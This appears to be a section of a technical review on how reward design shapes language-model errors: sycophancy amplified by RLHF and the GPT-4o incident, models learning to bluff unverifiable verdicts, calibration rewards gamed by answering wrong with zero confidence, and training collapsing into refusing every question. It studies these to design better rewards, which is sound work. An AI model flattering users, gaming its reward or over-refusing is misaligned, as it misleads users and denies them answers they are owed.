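Rewarding a model for correctness doesn't guarantee that its remaining errors are easy to see. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They assembled 2,728 items and sorted the false claims by how well volunteers could detect them within 20 seconds. Of the items, 1,114 contained obvious errors, such as describing a cloudy sky as clear. Another 715 contained errors that people often missed or took long to check, such as calling a boat "wooden" when its material is hard to make out. The other 899 contained no errors.

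Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model, from 60.7% to 77.3%. But when ten people judged false sentences from its image descriptions, they detected 70% of them before the training and 60% after it.

The detection rate can fall without the model having learned to deceive anyone. On the test questions, training removed 58% of the model's errors on the obvious items but only 36% on the hard ones. Errors on hard items therefore made up a larger share of those that remained, which would lower the detection rate even if no individual error had become more convincing. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, wrong answers to the same questions became harder to reject.

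Pang and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer receives a penalty proportional to 1 − a, where a is the share of people who judged the item correctly. An error that only one person in five can catch is therefore penalised four times as heavily as one that four in five can catch. The training algorithm raises all the penalties when the weighted error rate is above a set limit and lowers them when it is below. This increased accuracy further, to 79.0%, and people detected 77.2% of the remaining false sentences. The human test used only 100 sentences per model, and the method requires people to rate the difficulty of items in advance.

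### Drift towards the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when that belief is false. Here the context-changing test is reversed, because the model's answer should stay the same when the user adds "I think the answer is X" to a factual question. The correct answer hasn't changed, so a model that switches to X is following the wrong part of its context.

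Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance argument to this case. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(b · r) over agreeing answers, m₀ the average over correcting ones, and Z the average over all answers. RLHF then changes the probability of agreement by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

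Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. When the optimisation pressure, b, is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time agrees 40% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time agrees 2.7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is almost immune. But that protection weakens as b increases, and at b = 5 the second model agrees 60% of the time.

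They trace the reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. That average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare a correction with ten equally common agreeing answers. They choose each of the first nine over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is terrible, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. But once the optimisation strength b exceeds about 0.1, the policy mostly avoids the terrible answer, and agreement becomes more common.

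Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt containing a user's mistake and scored them with public reward models. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and higher for correction on the rest. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. To stop training from increasing agreement, they derived a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but they did not test it in training, and it would need a reliable detector of such agreement.

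Fein and colleagues looked only at questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations didn't work here, because it also reduced agreement with correct users or had other drawbacks. That makes sense, since agreeing with a user is often the right response.

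The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, partly reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training and had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. It said the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result.

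Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when users rate answers to their own prompts, as they do when they press thumbs-up. OpenAI's account fits this conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the account describes one update without a controlled comparison.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested for a wider indifference to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, and found that it increased systematically in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B after RLHF. This gives DeVilling's argument some experimental support, but both models are small and old. The study also tested larger models on political questions, but it used only finished versions, so those tests can't show what RLHF changed.

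### Evidence against a general effect

If RLHF generally made models more assured, instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) should sound more assured than their base versions. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, analysed 17 models using 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and stock phrases. Instruction-tuned models used some of these features far more often than human writers did. But in four pairs of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions did not differ significantly in their overall deviation from human text, with p-values above 0.25. Mahapatra concludes that RLHF does not make the problem worse.

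That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only two of the four pairs included an RLHF-tuned model. In one of those the average deviation nearly tripled, and in the other it fell by 14%. Across all four pairs, the changes ranged from that 14% fall to a thirteenfold increase. With so much variation, a test on 24 features could easily miss a real effect.

The features also measure style more than confidence. The most relevant one is hedging language, which the models used at 83% of the rate in human-written text. The models still hedge, but a frequency count can't show whether they hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong. The Tülu 3 models, which mostly became better at abstaining, are better evidence against a general effect. Preference data can teach a model to decline when raters recognise that a question has no answer.

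## Right-or-wrong grading and the reward for guessing

A program that compares answers with a key isn't affected by a confident tone, so it avoids one bias of raters and reward models. But most such programs give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", which encourages guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a model with no information about someone's birthday can expect 1/365 of a point for naming a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds however a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

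Developers compare models by such scores and choose training data and methods partly to raise them. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's instructions, the AI grader could still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

Right-or-wrong grading can favour the model that guesses more, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers earned credit, so they should always guess. GPT-5-mini then declined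 only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were right, so it couldn't answer most of the questions it had previously declined.

### Paying for abstention

Suppose that abstaining earns t points, for some t between 0 and 1, while right and wrong answers still earn 1 and 0. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is greater than t. Rewarding abstention in this way is equivalent to penalising wrong answers. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is best, and it turns the scores into 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

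With t = 0.75, the equivalent penalty is 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score with credit for abstaining is 0.8 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains. With the penalty, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should answer under both schemes. If its chance of being right is 70%, the expected score for answering is 0.7 with the credit and −0.2 with the penalty, so it should abstain under both.

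Chow published the threshold rule in 1970, and many human exams use it. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", which puts the marking scheme in the question itself. The best threshold depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Without the marking scheme in its input, a model has no basis for choosing the right threshold.

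They tested the idea on SimpleQA with a check against invented answers. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check and then with it. The net score is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy, scheme unstated | Net score, scheme unstated | Accuracy, scheme stated | Net score, scheme stated |
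|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns imply that, for GPT-5, the check removed wrong answers to about 30% of the questions and right answers to about 7%. Most users would welcome that trade, but a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring scheme, the check raised every model's score.

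However, the gain in accuracy under the stated scheme comes from a different prompt, which picks the better of the two answers. The researchers switched prompts because that scheme tells the model never to abstain. The check improves the net score even when the model doesn't know the scheme. The main benefit of stating the scheme is that models adjust their behaviour. Stating it raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 without any check. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, the adjustment was far too small. All four unchecked models scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better.

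Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. An open rubric therefore measures whether a model can control its guessing, but doesn't show how much it guesses by default.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions, penalises wrong answers in its main index by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were right barely more often than wrong.

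Scores have risen quickly since then. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest ranking with 67. Accuracy rose from 67% for Fable 5.1 to 79% for Fable 5.2, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 24% of questions to 12%. The remainder, mostly abstentions, stayed at about 9%, so the improvement came from more correct answers rather than more abstentions. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

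The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model can do well on this measure without knowing much. In the earlier ranking, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and there were probably many.

### Accuracy and confidence under RLVR

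RLVR typically uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward, so the argument for guessing applies to training as well. (The score also ignores whether an answer rests on the supplied sources, which is a separate problem.)

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 and DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.317 against 0.496. So a model can become better calibrated even as it guesses more.

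The results for Qwen 2.5 32B were less favourable. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered, a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on shared questions stayed at about 17%, and calibration became slightly worse. Imitating a reasoning model was enough to remove nearly all the abstentions, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Some of the unanswered questions may be formatting failures, because the researchers counted a question as "not attempted" when they could not extract an answer.

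In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with ordinary RLVR. During training, the model's average confidence on a set of competition problems, as implied by its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five sets of problems before and after training.

| Measure | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
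|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The overconfidence measure uses only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

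Ma and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that RLVR severely damages calibration. Training lowered the usual calibration error for both token probabilities and the model's stated confidence. It raised overconfidence for token probabilities but lowered it for stated confidence. (Under the paper's formula, overconfidence can't exceed the calibration error, but several reported values do, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.) The damage to separation is clearer, because after training the model's stated confidence was nearly useless for telling which answers were wrong.

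They also prove that training for accuracy and training for calibration can conflict. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, with an average confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with an average confidence of 0.85. Its overall confidence is 0.90, far above its accuracy of 0.50. If training raises the share of right answers to 60%, overall confidence rises to 0.91. If training can change only how often the model gives each answer, a calibration penalty that lowers overall confidence to 0.89 must also lower the share of right answers to 40%.

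More generally, let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the answer's confidence. By the covariance identity, training for accuracy changes average confidence at the rate Cov(R, φ). If right answers tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, this rate is positive, so training makes the model more confident even when it is already overconfident.

This explains why adding a calibration penalty can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't explain rising overconfidence. The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, but training raises that accuracy. In the example, accuracy rises by 10 points and confidence by only 1, so the gap between them shrinks. For the gap to grow, confidence in individual answers has to rise. RLVR plausibly causes this for token probabilities, because it concentrates probability on a few outputs, and that concentration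 can carry over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues go too far when they claim that the optimal policy must put all its probability on a single output, since any mixture of right answers earns the full reward, although the reward does nothing to preserve that variety.

Their remedy is to train the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. Only correctness affects the updates to the answer tokens, and only the accuracy of the confidence score affects those to the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence score combines the correctness of that answer with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. That share is a less noisy estimate of how hard the problem is for the model.

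This method reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When the researchers used the same components but let both rewards affect every token, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error roughly doubled to 0.258. This is good evidence that mixing the two rewards harms both accuracy and calibration, though it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model.

### When a checker can confirm only one verdict

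RLVR depends on being able to check the answer, but for some yes-or-no questions only one of the two answers can be confirmed. For example, a model can show that a program has a bug by supplying an input on which the program fails, which a checker can run. Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the tests may have missed a bug.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards of b for the verdict "correct", which the checker can't confirm, and r for "buggy" with a valid counterexample. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the chance that its counterexample is valid.

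They trained models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. Suppose that k of the n answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The average expected reward is (k · b + (n − k) · pr) / n. Subtracting this from each answer's expected reward gives

- for a bluff, (n − k)/n · (b − pr)
- for an attempt, k/n · (pr − b).

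Every group that contains both attempts and bluffs therefore reinforces attempts when pr > b and bluffs when pr < b. The baseline prediction is that honesty persists if pr/b > 1. One of the paper's code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

#### The pull of the correct programs

The baseline ignores the correct programs in the training data. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, approximately, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

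p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_correct · d) / (W_buggy · b).

Here p̃ is the success rate p, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The number d is the reward for the right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for the wrong one. The number s measures how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one. Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs of that kind, where h is the model's probability of saying "buggy".

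The product h(1 − h) is largest when the model gives each verdict half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. Once the model reliably recognises correct programs, W_correct becomes small and so does κ. The extra pull towards bluffing is therefore strongest early in training.

#### Tasks and results

In the code task, each correct Python function is paired with a buggy version that differs by one small change. In one pair, the correct function calculates the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1) · d, and the buggy one uses n − 2 instead. The other main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. To certify "underivable", it has to list everything that follows. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward "derivable" without requiring a valid proof, so that it plays the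 same role as "correct" in the code task.

Because the twins differ only in the detail that decides the answer, both tasks are versions of the context-changing test.

A run counted as surviving if the final model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the buggy programs or underivable goals, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or fewer. The researchers tested four versions of the Datalog task, two code models and a school mathematics task that rewarded abstention. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 did, but some just below 1 recovered.

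To find out why, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both had the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded the model for getting better at producing valid certificates.

On the easier Datalog problems, where pr/b started at 0.95, honesty under the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which moved pr/b above 1. The race in the paper's title is between bluffs crowding out attempts and the attempts improving. Honesty survives if the success rate rises enough before the attempts disappear.

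Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checker runs survived and every lottery run collapsed. On harder Datalog problems with pr/b = 0.92, three checker runs dropped to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered to only 20–47%, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Before these runs, the researchers had recorded a prediction that the checker runs would probably not survive but would stay above the lottery runs.

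#### The early dip and paying too much

In runs just above the threshold, honesty fell at first, as the κ term predicts. With pr/b at 1.07 and 1.25, honesty on the easier Datalog problems fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering. On code at 1.25, it fell nearly to zero, then began to recover and was still rising when training ended. A developer who looked only at the first few dozen steps could easily conclude that the reward had failed.

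The dip disappeared when training left out the correct programs. After ten steps, the model recognised 92% of the buggy programs, compared with 26% when training included correct ones. But nothing in training taught the model when to say "correct", so it soon called every correct program buggy.

Raising the reward for counterexamples too far has a similar effect. At pr/b = 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. They still recognised 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, so a measure of honesty based only on buggy programs would not have shown the drop. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated from the gradients that the drop would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

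These results suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once the success rate has risen. On the harder Datalog problems, the researchers first rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. When they then switched to the payoffs at which untrained models had dropped to 4–15% honest, the trained model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

#### What remains after the collapse

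A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. To test this, the researchers took the model before reinforcement learning and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on its internal activations, to separate the two. When they applied the same probe to ten collapsed models, it still scored derivable goals higher than underivable ones 92–99% of the time.

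The probe's scores had shifted, however, and with its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable goals as derivable, which matches the models' new answers. So the distinction was still present in the models' internal representations but no longer showed in their answers. The researchers tested this only on the easier Datalog task.

All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the thresholds come from one or two runs. On code, models collapsed at 0.95 and clearly avoided collapse only at 2, so the threshold there is only loosely located. But the experiment shows something that comparisons of finished models can't, which is that training the same model on the same task with the same checker can make it honest or make it bluff, depending on the size of two rewards.

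### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also encourage a model to state its uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

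If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.36 by reporting 0.6 and 0.20 by reporting complete certainty. Honest reporting earns an average of p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by improving its answers.

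#### Which confidence rewards can be gamed

A proper scoring rule isn't enough on its own, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by answering every question wrongly with a confidence of 0. (Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error as a measure of hallucination.) In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score learned to choose an invalid option and report zero confidence nearly every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier score, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

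*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward that makes honest confidence reports optimal prevents this exploit as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same stated confidence, whether or not the reward is bounded. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward for an honest report grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so the model benefits from being right as long as f(p) is at least g(p). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, instead says that the Brier score prevents the exploit because it is bounded, whereas the logarithmic penalty can grow without limit.

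Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the condition only has to hold near zero confidence. For RLCR, f(0) and g(0) are both 0, which just satisfies it. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1 and leaves g(0) at 0. The best expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below 0.5, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The doubled penalty fails the condition even though it is bounded, and Tan and colleagues also construct a reward that satisfies the condition with an unbounded penalty.

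They connect these rewards to the marking schemes above. Suppose a model takes the same exam under every threshold t, losing t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and answers only when its stated confidence is above t. Weighting each score by 2(1 − t) and adding them up gives exactly the RLCR reward. Rewarding the model's stated confidence in this way therefore trains it for all thresholds at once.

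To test whether models learn the exploit, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, after removing two documents from each question. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% with a plain correctness reward, 20.3% with RLCR's reward, 9.6% with the doubled Brier penalty, and 2.0% with correctness plus a logarithmic score. The last two rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one mathematics dataset, but the doubled penalty did almost no harm on another. So a single trial may not show that a reward can be gamed.

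The exploit was often to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Where the missing documents contained the answer, "Unknown" is arguably what a faithful model should say, but the reward counted it as wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model in this position should say with high confidence that it lacks information or guess with low confidence. But accuracy under the doubled penalty also fell on the easiest questions, from 62.7% to 53.0%, so the model was giving up on some questions it could have answered.

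#### The cost in accuracy

Tan and colleagues found that RLCR's reward usually gave about the same accuracy as plain RLVR. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. RLCR reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for plain RLVR with stated confidence and 60.4% for plain RLVR without stated confidence. On one set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. The reward doesn't favour wrong answers, so the likely cause is interference between the two training signals.

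Ma and colleagues' own method avoids most of this drawback, but Tan and colleagues point out that it doesn't use a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. If the target were whether each answer was right, a model that was right 60% of the time would do best by reporting 100% confidence. Averaging the target over eight attempts makes it less extreme, which probably explains the method's good calibration in practice.

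### Training a model to abstain

Many users would rather see "I don't know" than a wrong answer marked "20% confident". The obvious way to train a model to say so is to use the abstention reward t directly, but the model may learn to refuse every question.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave Qwen3-1.7B a reward of 1 for solving a mathematics problem, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error. With a standard policy gradient method, the model came to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, a model that solves few problems gets more reward by abstaining, so abstentions replace attempts before it has learned to solve more. Once nearly all its outputs are abstentions, the gradient almost vanishes, and the model has little chance of recovering.

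Bottman and Oblomkov saw the same collapse on school mathematics, where abstaining earns a certain reward and answering is a gamble. Their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the baseline predicts a risk of collapse at error penalties above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3 but stopped almost entirely with a penalty of about 9. At the higher penalty, an ideal model would have declined only the problems it had less than a 90% chance of getting right.

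Arora and colleagues' solution, GracefulRL, is to maximise a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − t) · log P(success) + t · log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the objective keeps pushing the model to attempt the problem. The second logarithm falls without limit as the chance of error approaches one, so the objective also pushes the model away from constant errors.

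This changes the model's best policy as well as how easily it learns. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability m. If m is at least t, the best policy is always to attempt the problem, as under the ordinary reward. If m is lower, the best policy under the ordinary reward is never to attempt it, but under the new objective it is to attempt it a fraction (1 − t)/(1 − m) of the time. With t = 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, that is 22%. The model makes some poor guesses, but these let it keep learning.

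The researchers trained one model for five values of t, each with its own instruction. These ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 8.9%. The model declined more than 70% of the problems. Its success rate fell by 3.1 points from at most 20.9%, so it lost at least a seventh of its right answers. It still had more successes at a given error rate than RLCR with a confidence cutoff.

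In Minesweeper, GracefulRL with a safe fallback even increased success. A model trained only to win cleared 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With a fallback reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, GracefulRL cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. The model trained only to win made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move that didn't lead to a win earned nothing. Standard training with the same fallback reward again produced a model that never finished a board.

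The mathematics model also became more cautious on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing context like the one about Betty and James. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that it refused to answer with the share of its refusals that were justified, rose from 0.472 at t = 0.2 to 0.677 at t = 0.8. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of similar size scored 0.590. The improvement is encouraging because the training included only mathematics. But if half of the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has an F1 score of 0.667, so the F1 score alone can't rule out that the model refuses too often.

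## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

RLVR needs a known answer or a set of tests for every problem, and these are expensive to write. Several methods instead compute the reward from the model's own outputs. These methods reward coherence most literally, although coherence here means agreement between outputs, or the model's certainty, more than polished prose.

### Rewards that need no answer key

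The simplest such reward is a majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program finds the most common final answer. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Training then proceeds as in RLVR.

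Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model's certainty about each token. For a response of T tokens, the reward is

(1/T) · Σₜ D(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A step at which the model considers them equally likely scores 0, a step with 70% on one token and 10% on each of the others scores 0.43, and a step with 97% on one and 1% on each of the others scores 2.08. The score is the same whichever token gets the 97%.

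Entropy minimisation, a closely related method, usually rewards low average entropy in the model's next-token distributions, though some versions reward the log-probability of the whole response.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), labels a whole dataset at once. For questions such as "Is this solution correct?", it searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict well from one another. It measures this mutual predictability as the sum of log P(label | all the other labels). The consistency requirement rules out, for example, marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without it, the search could score highly by marking everything correct, because each label would be easy to predict. Developers can then train a model on the labels.

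### Amplifying what the model already prefers

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer and b = 1, each round of the policy formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer's probability drops to 40% after one round, then to 31%, 17% and 4%. If it starts at 55% instead, it rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96%, because the calculation uses only the model's probabilities and not which answer is right.

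Under majority voting, each round of the policy formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by eᵇ. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that the policy converges to the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and its probability keeps rising. The second condition is slightly too weak, because a probability can keep rising but level off below 1. The conclusion holds if every round reaches the optimum. The paper also extends the argument to certainty and entropy rewards. To test it, the researchers trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right.

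Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by bad luck in sampling from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce the first kind but make the second more certain. With the 45% model, a vote of 101 samples picks the wrong answer about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 picks it 99.9% of the time. The votes alone can't reveal the problem, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

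Current models make unanimous mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Majority voting would reward all six. Agreement was also worse than the models' stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.77 and 0.79, against 0.96 and 0.94). Seventeen errors are far too few to estimate how common unanimous mistakes are, and three extra answers measure agreement only coarsely.

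Certainty rewards can go wrong even when the majority is right. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 55% of the time through ten equally common chains of reasoning, and a wrong answer 45% of the time through a single chain. A majority vote counts only the final answers, so the right one wins. But squaring the probability of each complete response raises the wrong answer's share to 87% after one round, because all of its probability is in one response.

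### Where the gains come from

These methods have nevertheless produced large gains. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with the certainty reward, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with the true answers raised it to 63.6%. On a programming benchmark that neither method had trained for, the certainty reward raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the true answers lowered it to 8.5%.

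Zuo and colleagues attribute their gains partly to what they call a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most responses were wrong, but their answers varied so much that most didn't match the vote's answer and correctly received 0, even when the vote was also wrong.

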